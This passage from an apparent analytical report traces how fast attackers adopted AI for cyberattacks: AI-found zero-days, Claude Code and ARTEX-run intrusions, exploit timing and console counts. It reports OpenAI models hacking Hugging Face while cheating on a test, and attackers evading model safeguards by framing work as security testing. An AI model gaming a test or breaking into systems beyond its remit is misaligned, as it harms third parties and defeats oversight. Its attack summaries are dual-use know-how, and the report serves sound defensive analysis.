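So neither claim holds in general. The delay seems to depend more on the kind of task than on the kind of attacker. State groups were asking chatbots for research and translations by 2023, but the first known state-group malware to query a model appeared in mid-2025.

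### States with their own models

Any government can run an open-weight model on its own computers, and one with a strong AI industry can also ask a domestic company for private access. In both cases, no foreign company has logs to publish. The remaining evidence is leaks and whatever investigators find on victims' computers, which may not show that AI was used. If Emerald Sleet had used a private model to research the experts it targeted, its phishing emails would have looked the same.

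The Mali case shows how much AI use a provider's logs can miss. Anthropic saw the surveillance system only because the consultant used Claude to design it. The finished system runs a local model on the government's own computers, so banning the consultant's account stopped the design work but did not affect the system. Klein told Axios that other actors had also moved to open models after Anthropic's safeguards or bans made Claude too difficult to use.

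Chinese groups have used ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini even though Chinese companies publish some of the best open-weight models. They may have found the American products better or more convenient, which will matter less as the gap between those products and open-weight models narrows.

The public record also contains little about the United States and its closest allies. The five groups named in 2024 all worked for America's rivals. American AI companies sell to US government agencies and have little reason to publish how those agencies use AI for hacking. The first state to use a language model in a real intrusion may therefore be missing from the record.

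## How soon did attackers use AI to find unknown software flaws?

By early 2026, state-backed groups were routinely using AI for research, translation and coding. Finding a software flaw that nobody else knows about is much harder, and attackers seem to have started using AI for it later. Google showed in November 2024 that AI could find such flaws. The first public report of attackers using it this way came eighteen months later, on 11 May 2026. As far as Google could tell, the criminals involved had planned an attack but not carried it out.

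Attackers were already eager for zero-days, so a lack of interest doesn't explain the delay. In late 2025, Google's analysts wrote in The Cipher Brief that attackers target security researchers, infiltrate technology companies and spend heavily to get them. The analysts saw only "scant signs" of attackers using AI to find new flaws. They expected this to happen imminently, and it did about half a year later.

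### What defenders demonstrated

Google built an AI agent called Big Sleep to look for unknown flaws. In November 2024 the company announced that Big Sleep had found one in SQLite, a widely used database program, before the faulty code reached an official release. By late 2025 Big Sleep had found more than 20 flaws. In two cases, Google combined Big Sleep with threat intelligence and caught a zero-day that attackers were preparing to use. The attackers had presumably found both by older methods.

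Other automated flaw finders appeared in 2025. That August, finalists in a contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, presented systems that had found 18 previously unknown flaws in real open-source software. The start-up AISLE then used AI to find 12 such flaws in OpenSSL, the encryption software that much of the internet depends on (Schneier, *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, February 2026).

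Big Sleep was an internal Google tool, so criminals could not sign up for it, but by February 2026 at the latest they could buy access to something comparable. *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of testing Claude Opus 4.6, a model on general sale. Anthropic reported that the model found serious flaws, some unnoticed for decades, in software that other automated tools had already tested for millions of hours. The access delay from Google's first demonstration was therefore fifteen months at most.

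Real alarm came two months later, in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws on its own. Anthropic did not sell access to it. The restricted release, called Project Glasswing, was meant to give defenders a head start, and participants included Apple, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. According to Ee and Kraprayoon, the US Treasury urged major banks to test their systems before Mythos became public. OpenAI chose a wider release with graduated safeguards and let qualifying defenders use GPT-5.4-Cyber.

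### The first criminal case

Google reported in May 2026 that several prominent criminals had worked together to plan a mass attack. They had an exploit for an unknown flaw in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. The exploit let an intruder skip the second login step, such as a code sent to a phone. It worked only with a valid username and password, so the criminals would also have needed stolen logins.

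Google told the tool's maker, which issued a fix. Google thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reported that errors in the criminals' implementation had probably hindered them, so they might have failed anyway.

Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped both find the flaw and write the exploit. The exploit's code had a textbook layout, long tutorial-style comments, and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. Google also pointed to the type of flaw, an exception written by the tool's developer that contradicted the login rules. Conventional scanners tend to miss such contradictions because they look for crashes and badly handled data, while a language model can often work out what the code was meant to do.

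The evidence that AI wrote the script is stronger than the evidence that AI found the flaw. A criminal would have little reason to invent a severity score for a secret exploit, so a model very probably wrote the script. But a person could have noticed the flaw and then asked a model to write the code, and human researchers found contradictions like this one long before AI could. Google didn't publish any prompts or account records that would show whether a person or a model found the flaw. The case is therefore not a first confirmed use, because the evidence is indirect and no victim is known.

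### Whether the criminals used Mythos

Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026) noted that nobody had identified the model the criminals used, though Google did not believe it was its own Gemini. It was natural to connect Google's report with the Mythos announcement because the report came out about a month later.

The criminals probably did not use Mythos. Only a small group had access, and within those few weeks the criminals would have had to get hold of the model, find the flaw, write the exploit and plan a campaign, all before Google discovered it and alerted the software's maker. Other models could have found the flaw. Google says that leading models are good at spotting this kind of flaw, and open-weight models were only months behind them.

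If the criminals used an ordinary commercial or open-weight model, no restriction on Mythos could have stopped them. The restriction may still have prevented other attacks, since prevented attacks don't appear in the record, but it probably couldn't have delayed skilled users for long. In October 2026, six months after Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous to sell, the security company XBOW used a public OpenAI model to build an attack on the Chrome browser. The work took six days, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026). The attack combined three flaws, which Google has since fixed, and let XBOW run its own code on a Windows computer.

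State-backed groups also used AI to study software flaws. Google saw the North Korean group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Another group asked Gemini to look for flaws in router software. Others experimented with a collection of more than 85,000 old vulnerability reports from a Chinese website, which can help a model find flaws it would otherwise miss. Using the reports this way is a mild version of Toner's worst case, in which a new technique makes models already in circulation better at hacking. Google did not report any zero-day attack resulting from this work.

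### Later cases

More cases followed in the second half of 2026, but in most of them it is unclear whether attackers used AI to find the flaw or only to exploit it.

| Became public | Target | Unknown flaws | Did AI find them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Users of a web administration tool (planned) | One | Probably, judging by the code and the type of flaw |
| July 2026 | Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | At least three, some in OpenAI's own systems | Yes, but OpenAI's models were acting without instructions from a human attacker |
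| October 2026 | DIVD, a Dutch group that reports software flaws | Two | Unclear |
| November 2026 | A medical imaging app | One | Possibly, during the attack |

The Hugging Face break-in has the best evidence. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had hacked the platform while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. No criminal was involved, so the break-in isn't an example of criminals adopting AI. But it shows more clearly than any laboratory test could have that by July 2026 AI could find and combine unknown flaws in the real systems of two technology companies.

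*AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds* (Paganini, 2026) reports that an AI agent used two zero-days in the helpdesk software Zammad to take full control of a DIVD server within seconds, stole data and moved on to other services. Because the takeover was so fast, the agent probably had the flaws before the attack began, and a person may have found them. In the attack on the medical imaging app, the agents got in through a zero-day after a day of failed attempts, according to *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026). They may have searched for a new flaw after the known ones failed, though their operator could also have supplied it.

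There may be many more cases that nobody can recognise, because victims cannot tell from a flaw whether attackers used AI to find it. Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of 8 per month in 2025, according to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. If attackers had started to use AI to find flaws on a large scale, one would expect an increase like this. But better detection would also raise the count, and the jump to 22 appears in only a single month.

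### Many more flaws, few of them attacked

The clearest effect of the new models has been on the number of flaws that defenders disclose. A disclosed flaw normally gets an entry in a public catalogue called CVE. Epoch AI counts the high- and critical-severity entries from 21 major organisations, such as Microsoft, Apple and Linux. These organisations published about 1,550 such entries in June 2026 and about 2,500 in July. Their highest monthly total before the Mythos announcement was roughly 490.

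Epoch AI thinks that part of this increase came from greater interest in looking for flaws, not only from better tools. The figures also leave out flaws that researchers have found but not yet made public, and Anthropic says Project Glasswing alone had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Most importantly, the figures count disclosures, not attacks. Software makers usually disclose a flaw when they fix it, so the jump in June and July mostly shows how quickly defenders started using the new models. Defenders took two or three months to use them on a large scale, by which time attackers had made only one known attempt. The real gap is probably smaller, because attackers hide the flaws they find, while defenders publish them.

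Attackers have exploited few of the flaws found with AI. In VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the security researcher Patrick Garrity identified 1,061 such flaws and confirmed that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, compared with 1.4% of all flaws. Anthropic had reported 23,019 findings. Garrity could trace 126 of them to published CVE entries, and attackers had exploited one of those. Joos (2026) concluded in *AI finds plenty of security flaws* that defenders can learn very little about their risk from the number of flaws alone.

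However, the two percentages aren't quite comparable. The 1.4% is the number of flaws newly known to be exploited in the half-year (495) divided by the number published in that half-year. Of those 495 flaws, 148 had been public for more than a year, but most flaws found by AI are too recent to have been public for that long. Without them, the overall figure falls to about 1.0%, slightly below the figure for AI. With only 14 cases, the true AI rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 2.2%, so the data can't show whether flaws found by AI are safer or more dangerous than others.

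VulnCheck's figure is also almost no help in estimating how many flaws attackers find with AI. The 1,061 flaws come mostly from researchers who reported what they found and took credit for it, and criminals who find a flaw with AI will not register it as an AI discovery. The low rate is still good news about defenders, since it is what one would see if they were finding and fixing flaws before anyone attacked.

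Attackers can exploit flaws that defenders find with AI, without using AI to search for flaws themselves. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) describes a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that a research agent from Hacktron AI found. The flaw was disclosed in February 2026. One group of attackers exploited it within four days, and five more groups did so within a week. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports Google's finding that half of the flaws probably discovered by AI let an attacker run programs on the victim's computer remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google attributes most of that difference to researchers directing their AI agents at the most sensitive code.

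Garrity concluded that people had "overhyped" AI flaw-finding and that its impact so far was "real but modest". That was a fair reading of the data up to June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, the August rise in zero-days and the two autumn attacks.

### The PHP leak

People who find a serious flaw normally keep it secret until the maker has a fix, so attackers and defenders learn of it on the same day. In October 2026, that secrecy failed for two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*.

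News of the flaw leaked before the fix was ready, so attackers no longer had to guess which software was worth searching. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* describes a widespread fear that attackers with AI would move faster than the repairs. The leak led the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others to temporarily limit access to their own websites before anyone had shown that an attack was under way.

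PHP's developers released the fixes on 21 October. Within days, people had posted hundreds of supposed exploits. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, though SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no sign of mass attacks.

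Useless exploits were already common in 2025. CIO Dive reported that VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits that year, 16.5% more than in 2024, and attributed much of the increase to AI-generated code, a lot of which did not work. Broken exploits can still waste defenders' time, because somebody has to test them to find the few that work.

Website owners had at most five days between the release of the fixes and the first successful attacks on the decoys. Large sites acted in that time, though partly by restricting their own visitors. The case also exposes a weakness in programmes like Project Glasswing, which build up large numbers of secret, unrepaired flaws that are useful to defenders only until they leak. VulnCheck reported that more than 150 of the flaws Anthropic found had passed Anthropic's own disclosure deadline without being made public.

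### Time-to-exploit

Security companies have measured attackers' speed for years with a figure called time-to-exploit, the interval between the disclosure of a flaw and its first known exploitation. The latest figures look like this:

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant's time-to-exploit | 63 days, seven years before | Below zero |
| VulnCheck's median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in the first half of 2026 |
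| VulnCheck's share of exploited flaws attacked on or before the day of publication | 28.93% in 2025 | 23.43% in the first half of 2026 |
| CrowdStrike's share of cases in which attackers picked up public exploit code in under 48 hours | – | 88% in the first half of 2026 |

The Mandiant figures appear in Zafran's *Google confirms AI built a zero day for mass exploitation*. The average time-to-exploit can fall below zero because zero-days count as negative numbers. Suppose attackers exploit one flaw 30 days before its disclosure and two others 5 and 10 days after. The average is minus 5 days, even though two of the three victims had some time to prepare. The decline began years before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

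VulnCheck's figures seem to conflict, with a shorter median time to exploitation but a smaller share of immediate attacks. The number of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication hardly changed from 2024 to 2026, at about 200 in each period VulnCheck compared. So the lower median seems to come from flaws that attackers began exploiting after the first month. Part of the drop may not reflect faster attackers, because the number of published flaws grew by 45% in half a year, which gave attackers many more recent flaws to choose from. Even if they had picked targets at random and worked at the same speed as before, the typical exploited flaw would have been newer.

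CrowdStrike starts counting later than the others, when someone publishes code that demonstrates an attack. By then the hardest work is done, so an interval of hours is less surprising. But the whole sequence from disclosure to attack can also be short. React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software, became public together with its fixes on 3 December 2025, working exploit code appeared the next day, and two Chinese groups were attacking within 24 hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026). CrowdStrike followed up signs of attacks at more than 80 victims in the first four days.

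AI is probably speeding up the work of turning published fixes into attacks. A fix reveals what was wrong with the old code, and a model can compare the two versions and suggest how to attack anyone who hasn't updated. In November 2026, Google described Russian-speaking attackers who used such a system and also let AI agents do the rest of the break-in. Google's earlier figures also suggest that attackers have gained more from AI on known flaws than on unknown ones. Google recorded 127 exploited flaws in 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026. Zero-days averaged 8 a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, which leaves about 31 flaws exploited only after disclosure in 2025 and about 53 in the eight months of 2026. The monthly rate for these known flaws rose about two and a half times, while the rate for zero-days rose by less than half. Google's researchers think attackers may find it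 easier to use AI on published fixes than to search for new flaws. If so, that would help explain why attackers were slow to use AI to find new flaws.

Time-to-exploit measures how quickly attackers start using a newly disclosed flaw, which is a poor guide to how quickly they will adopt the next AI capability. A disclosed flaw comes with a description, often with sample code, and becomes less useful to attackers every day as users install the fix, so attackers have to hurry. An AI capability doesn't expire in that way, so attackers can wait until it is cheap and reliable, and they may have to learn new skills and change how they work before it becomes profitable. Time-to-exploit also covers only flaws that attackers exploited. Google saw attacks on one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026, and a similar calculation for AI capabilities would leave out every capability that criminals tried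 and abandoned.

The comparison is more useful as a guide to the fastest case, since it shows that some attackers can exploit a new opportunity within a day when it is valuable, easy to use and about to disappear. If a new model gives them many such opportunities at once, the delay that matters is how long defenders need to install fixes. The US cybersecurity agency CISA now recommends installing fixes for the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days.

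## How soon did attackers let AI agents run whole intrusions?

Finding a flaw is only one part of an intrusion. Somebody also has to choose a target, get in, collect passwords, move on to other computers and copy the data. In known cases from before 2025, attackers carried out these steps themselves and asked AI for help with some. An AI agent can carry out the steps on its own, so the attacker mainly has to set a goal and check the results.

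The first known case of an attacker letting a coding agent run a whole intrusion came at most five months after that agent's release. But agents began running intrusions in large numbers only about a year later, in the autumn of 2026, after a Chinese engineer published a free tool called ARTEX.

### Two campaigns with Claude Code

Anthropic released Claude Code as a limited preview in February 2025 and made it generally available that May. Anthropic designed it for programmers, so it can read files, run commands, check the results and try again, which intruders also spend much of their time doing.

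In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Claude Code helped the criminal find targets, collect passwords and get into networks. It also picked out data worth stealing, studied the victims' finances to suggest ransoms, and drafted the demands, some for more than $500,000. The criminal gave it standing instructions and directed the operation. Anthropic didn't estimate how much of the work the AI had done.

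Anthropic stopped the operation in July, so attackers took at most five months from the preview, and about two months from general release, to start using the capability.

The second campaign, an espionage operation, relied more heavily on AI. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it on 13 November. A Chinese state-backed group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at about four to six points per campaign, for example to approve the move from scouting to attack or to decide which data to take.

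It isn't clear what Anthropic's 80–90% measures, but it is presumably a judgement about effort, which outsiders can't check. Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, so simply counting actions would have put the human share far below 10%. The figure is also a poor guide to how much the people mattered, because the few decisions they kept determined who became a victim.

Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. The attackers had to spend time checking its results, and Anthropic saw this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Such mistakes are less of a problem for a group with 30 targets, which can drop a failed attempt and move on, than for one that needs to get into a particular ministry.

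Anthropic detected this campaign within seven months of the preview and four months of general release, and the public learned of it two months later. Someone may have done the same thing earlier with a model whose use nobody logs.

### More than 600 firewalls

The next large case involved a less skilled attacker. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. Companies place these devices between their networks and the internet. Amazon's threat intelligence team disclosed the campaign on 20 February, an unusually short reporting delay.

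The attacker got in through firewall login pages that the owners had left open to the internet and protected with weak passwords and no second login step. This required no flaw in the firewalls themselves. The attacker used commercial AI services to help plan the campaign and write its tools. Amazon judged that the attacker had limited technical ability and tended to abandon well-defended networks for easier ones.

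According to Amazon, the attacker used AI mostly to plan and write code, rather than as an agent to run each break-in. The campaign shows AI letting a weak attacker work on a much larger scale, but the campaign was less autonomous than the Chinese operation of the previous autumn.

### Free frameworks before ARTEX

The groups in both Anthropic cases had to adapt a coding tool for their attacks. Agent frameworks made for testing a network's defences save attackers much of that work, and several were free to download long before ARTEX.

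HexStrike AI became public in the summer of 2025. In early September, the security company Check Point reported that forum members were already discussing how to use it against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix products, and that some claimed to have succeeded. These claims came only from the attackers, so they do not establish a first confirmed use. More than a year later, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) provided better evidence by including HexStrike AI among the frameworks that Google has seen attackers running.

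CyberStrikeAI appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in late 2025. The security firm Team Cymru found it on a server linked to the FortiGate campaign, so at least one attacker probably had it within about three months. But Team Cymru counted only 21 internet addresses running it between 20 January and 26 February 2026, and some of those may have belonged to legitimate testers.

Attackers ran larger operations in the autumn. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes one campaign against targets in Japan, and in November the security company Kaspersky described another against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. In the second campaign, the attackers used CyberStrikeAI after breaking in, and went from exploring a network to controlling all of it.

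The Chinese security company ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026 and discontinued the free version about two months later because of the abuse, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). Users had already made more than 1,300 copies (forks) on GitHub, and some remain available. The project's front page had included an instruction to use the software only on systems the user owned or had permission to test.

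### ARTEX from August to November

ARTEX works in a similar way. The user connects a language model and describes an objective in ordinary words, and the program creates a team of agents that specialise in different parts of an intrusion. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026), which draws on observations from inside attackers' control consoles, found that the agents often pursued the objective with very little human involvement.

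Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, dates ARTEX's release on GitHub to August 2026, while LeMagIT's *Test d’intrusion* (2026) puts it in July. The FBI says attackers have used ARTEX since at least August. Attackers therefore started using it within a month if it came out in August, and within two months if it came out in July.

Its spread is unusually easy to follow, because each user has to run a web console and many leave theirs exposed to the internet. The security firm Intezer counted exposed consoles in scans from 1 June to 24 November. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) gives the results, and the table adds an estimate for September.

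| Period in 2026 | New exposed consoles | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August | Fewer than 10 a week | The earliest attacks known to the FBI |
| 1 September to 8 October | Almost 150 a week on average (estimate) | Security firms linked ARTEX to state-aligned intrusions |
| 8 October | – | The developer withdrew ARTEX, and an English translation appeared |
| 9 October to 24 November | 900 to 1,300 a week | Microsoft reported an attack by a Chinese state-backed group (21 October), Google published advice for defenders (30 October) and the FBI issued an alert (13 November) |

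ARTEX's developer, who uses the name Autumn-27, wrote on GitHub that malicious use ran "entirely counter to my original intent" and that ARTEX would become closed-source (Cox, 2026, *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*). Cox spoke to several people who were still distributing copies. By 24 November, users had forked the English translation more than 6,900 times, and on one day that month a new fork appeared about every two minutes.

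Withdrawing ARTEX didn't stop its spread, but it probably didn't cause the spread either. Of the 8,427 consoles that Intezer found, 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal, but the growth had started earlier. Of the 831 that appeared before the withdrawal, at most about 45 could have appeared in August, when there were fewer than 10 new consoles a week. Nearly all the rest must have appeared in September and the first week of October, so the weekly number had already grown more than tenfold while the original was still online.

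The English translation explains only part of the later growth. Among consoles with a readable title, 80% had an interface in Chinese, 19% in English and about 1% in Korean. The interface language doesn't reliably show who the user was, but most people were evidently still installing Chinese versions. News coverage may have brought in more users than the translation did. Attackers had used ARTEX against South Korean and Japanese financial institutions, causing national scandals in both countries, and more people learned about the tool with each new report.

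Official warnings lagged behind this growth. The FBI issued its alert at least ten weeks after the first attacks it knew about. At 900 or more new consoles a week, over 5,000 had appeared by then. Google Threat Intelligence Group's advice, in *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), came out two weeks before the alert but three weeks into the period of fastest growth.

### What a console count can show

Many of the consoles belong to researchers and to companies that test clients' defences with permission, rather than to attackers. Intezer also counted internet addresses, so it counted a console again when it moved to a new server. This probably happened often, because the typical console stayed reachable for only eight days.

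Check Point counted fewer systems. On 5 November it reported 2,557 that had hosted ARTEX, of which 1,608 were live and open to the public. Intezer's weekly numbers imply more than 4,000 by that date. Check Point may have finished counting earlier or used stricter criteria, but the difference is large enough that the exact totals aren't very reliable. The increase is much more certain, since about 4,200 consoles were online in the last week of Intezer's data alone.

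Nobody knows what share of the exposed ARTEX consoles belonged to criminals or spies. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reported in November that at least a tenth of more than 1,400 exposed consoles sat alongside other malicious tools. This suggests that some belonged to attackers, although legitimate testers use some of the same tools. Snorre (2026), in *Inside Cairn*, studied another free framework and judged that more than 20 exposed control panels were probably malicious, but also found a considerable number that seemed to belong to legitimate testers.

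If one in ten of the consoles online during a single week in late November belonged to attackers, about 420 were malicious. Public reports had linked only 26 groups to free frameworks of any kind, according to Miessler's index. One group can run many consoles, but the comparison still suggests that most malicious use of ARTEX has not been publicly described. The count also misses consoles behind firewalls or on private networks, which careful attackers are more likely to use.

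Investigators have described serious attacks that used ARTEX, which shows that people were not just downloading it. Microsoft found that Chinese state-backed hackers had used it in an attack on ConnectWise, whose software other companies use to manage their computers. Amazon saw several China-linked groups use ARTEX, including to steal paid access to AI models on a large scale. The FBI says that in some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the victim.

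Attackers were probably using ARTEX routinely by November, about three months after its release. Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months*, notes that attackers also adopted older testing tools such as Cobalt Strike and Metasploit, but much more slowly. But the delay before routine use is more than a year if measured from the first free frameworks, and about 21 months if measured from the preview of Claude Code.

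### A new tool for cheap models

ARTEX users can connect models from Anthropic or OpenAI, but Chinese models were the most common in the attackers' consoles that the FBI examined. The "Flash" versions of DeepSeek were much more common than the rest. The FBI attributes their popularity to their balance of ability and low cost, and to the lack of visible safeguards when a user presents the work as a security test.

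So the wave of attacks began when somebody published a convenient framework for using models that were already cheap and available, not when a company released a new leading model. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike compares the model to a car's engine and the framework to its body and wheels.

Tests support the idea that the framework can matter this much. The consultancy Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network. Only Claude Mythos finished, but a cheap framework then closed the gap (Constantin, 2026, *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*). Researchers at the security company Lasso also found that the framework can influence results as much as the model does (Underhill, 2026, *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results*).

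Good cheap models seem to have been necessary for the wave, but its date depended on the tool. ARTEX probably would have failed with the cheap models of 2024. But if better models had been the whole explanation, the older frameworks should have taken off at the same time, because their users could connect the new models too. Intezer used the same method to count several other frameworks, and found that ARTEX was by far the most widely deployed even though it was the newest. Intezer's totals for PentAGI and Cairn are too low, because both were online before the count began, but this is unlikely to account for such a wide margin.

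This is a problem for anyone who uses model evaluations to predict attacks. A developer could have tested a cheap model in the spring of 2026, correctly found that it could not break into a network by itself, and released it. A few months later, somebody else's free program would have made that result outdated.

Experts disagree about how much skill the tools still require. Guillaume Valadon of the security company GitGuardian told ABC News that "even my grandmother can use it", and Meyers said that attackers now need only intent. Both work for companies that sell protection, and in Cisco Talos' logs from earlier in 2026, novices struggled to get results from coding assistants. ARTEX removes some of the problems that stopped them, since the user no longer has to divide the work into steps. Meyers also said that the agents exploit the same kinds of weakness as human hackers, but faster and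 across more targets. Like the attacker in the FortiGate case, a novice with ARTEX may therefore do well against neglected systems and badly against well-maintained ones.

### Attackers who built their own

Several attackers used language models or AI agents in their operations without waiting for a finished product. Google's September 2026 report described a criminal who used a team of agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours, according to CyberInsider. In August, attackers used language models to test known flaws in the print management software PaperCut and compile lists of targets, then went after hundreds of organisations. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes one operator with 12 agents whose targets in 11 countries included Taiwan's emergency services.

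The clearest claim of full automation came on 16 November, when Google described a system called exploit_agent. It turns newly published security fixes for popular web applications into exploits and runs them. Google found it on an exposed server, along with data stolen from what seemed to be mainly French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in the code were in Russian, but Google did not name a group or a country.

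Otto reported this as the first cyberattack that AI ran from end to end with no human involvement. Google described it more narrowly. Its analyst Kelli Vanderlee told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026) that it was the first case Google had identified in which an attacker used language models to automate discovering the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to break in.

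The narrower version fits the published evidence better. The server also held scripts for exploring a victim's network, guessing passwords and keeping access, but ordinary scripts can do those things without AI, and a person may have decided when to run them. Somebody set up the system and apparently chose to concentrate on French websites. It is described as a "pilot" in one of the Russian comments, so it may have been an early trial. The system attacked flaws that already had fixes, so anyone who had installed the fixes in time was safe.

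Even on the narrow reading, this went further than the 2025 espionage campaign, in which people had to approve the step from scouting to attack. OpenAI's models had already hacked Hugging Face without anyone's approval during a test in July 2026. Google observed exploit_agent in the quarter before its report, so attackers were deliberately running something comparable within about four months of that hack.

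Google says that current agent frameworks give up stealth for speed and leave traces that help defenders detect them. It expects the frameworks to become stealthier as models improve. Some attackers may already have used stealthier agents without being noticed.

### How often AI does the attacking

Individual cases can't show how common AI-run intrusions have become. *AI Hacking Incidents*, the ledger of published reports, also records how much of each attack the AI carried out. It counts an AI as assisting a person if it only wrote a phishing email or cloned a voice, and as semi-autonomous or autonomous if it did attack work itself.

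| Year | Reported attacks | AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The ledger's first 46 entries, which run through February 2025, the month of Claude Code's preview, all describe AI assisting a person. Chance is unlikely to explain why none of the 27 attacks from 2024 was run by an AI agent. If the true share had been 16%, as in 2025, the probability of seeing none would have been less than 1%.

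Changes in what people choose to publish could explain part of the rise from 16% to 45%. In 2026, an attack run by agents was more newsworthy than another phishing email written by a chatbot, and exposed consoles made attacks by agents easy for researchers to find. But if the real mix of attacks had stayed the same, the likelihood of publishers reporting an attack by agents, relative to other AI-assisted attacks, would have had to rise about fourfold. Some shift is plausible, but one that large seems unlikely given that thousands of ARTEX consoles appeared that year.

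The 45% is a share of reported attacks in which somebody had already noticed AI, so it can't be applied to cyberattacks in general. Most of the attack work was also not fully autonomous. Of the 92 such attacks in 2025 and 2026, *AI Hacking Incidents* classes 67 as semi-autonomous and 25 as run by the AI on its own.

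## Why are some capabilities taken up in weeks and others in years?

Attackers were using ARTEX within two months of its release, but free face-swapping software had circulated for more than four years before the earliest well-documented fraud. The table lists the main cases in order of release, with the earliest known use of each capability and the quality of the evidence. Several of these uses are not confirmed, because the evidence is indirect or there was no known victim.

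| Capability | Release | Earliest known use | Routine use | Delay to earliest known use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face swapping | Early 2018, free download | September 2022, loan fraud in Hong Kong (the Arup theft came in January 2024) | Not shown | Over 4 years | Strong: police investigation and arrests |
| Voice cloning | Available online by 2019 | March 2019, British energy company | Unclear | Unknown | Weak: an insurer's opinion |
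| Chatbot help with criminal coding | 30 November 2022, free website | 21 December 2022, an experiment with no known victim | January 2026 | 3 weeks | Good for the experiment: the poster confirmed it |
| Chatbot research by state-backed groups | 30 November 2022, free website | During 2023 | Late 2025 | 14½ months at most | Strong: OpenAI's and Microsoft's records |
| Malware that queries a model | 12 November 2024, open weights | July 2025, LameHug | Not shown | 8 months at most | Strong: the malware contained its instructions to the model |
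| Coding agent that runs an intrusion | February 2025, limited preview of Claude Code | By July 2025 | Autumn 2026, mostly with other tools | 5 months at most | Strong: Anthropic's logs |
| CyberStrikeAI | Late 2025, free download | January or February 2026 | Not shown | About 3 months | Fair: found on a server linked to attacks |
| Finding unknown flaws | On sale by February 2026 | Reported May 2026, a planned attack | Not shown | About 3 months from that date, 18 from Google's demonstration | Indirect: style of the code and type of flaw |
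| ARTEX | July or August 2026, free download | August 2026 | November 2026 | Under 2 months | Strong: the FBI and several companies |

### Are the delays getting shorter?

The delays in the table fall from years at the top to weeks at the bottom. Two distortions would produce much the same pattern even if attackers had not become faster.

Better detection is one reason the measured delay could shrink even if attackers got no faster. Suppose attackers always take two months to start using a new capability. If investigators in 2023 noticed nothing until the twelfth month, they would have measured a delay of a year, while investigators who caught the first attack in 2026 would have measured two months. Detection did improve over this period. OpenAI published no threat reports before February 2024, and by the autumn of 2026 security firms were scanning the internet for exposed ARTEX consoles.

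The other distortion comes from leaving out capabilities that nobody has yet seen attackers use. Suppose five capabilities appear in 2018, and attackers first use them after 1, 3, 12, 30 and 50 months. The average delay is about 19 months. Now suppose five more appear in August 2026 and will have the same five delays. By early December attackers have used only the first two, so the average is 2 months. Similarly, ARTEX had been public for five months at most, so it could not have shown a longer delay.

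Of the 154 free agent frameworks in Miessler's index, only the 14 with known attacks could be included in an average delay. That average would make attackers appear to pick up new frameworks quickly, when they seem to ignore most of them.

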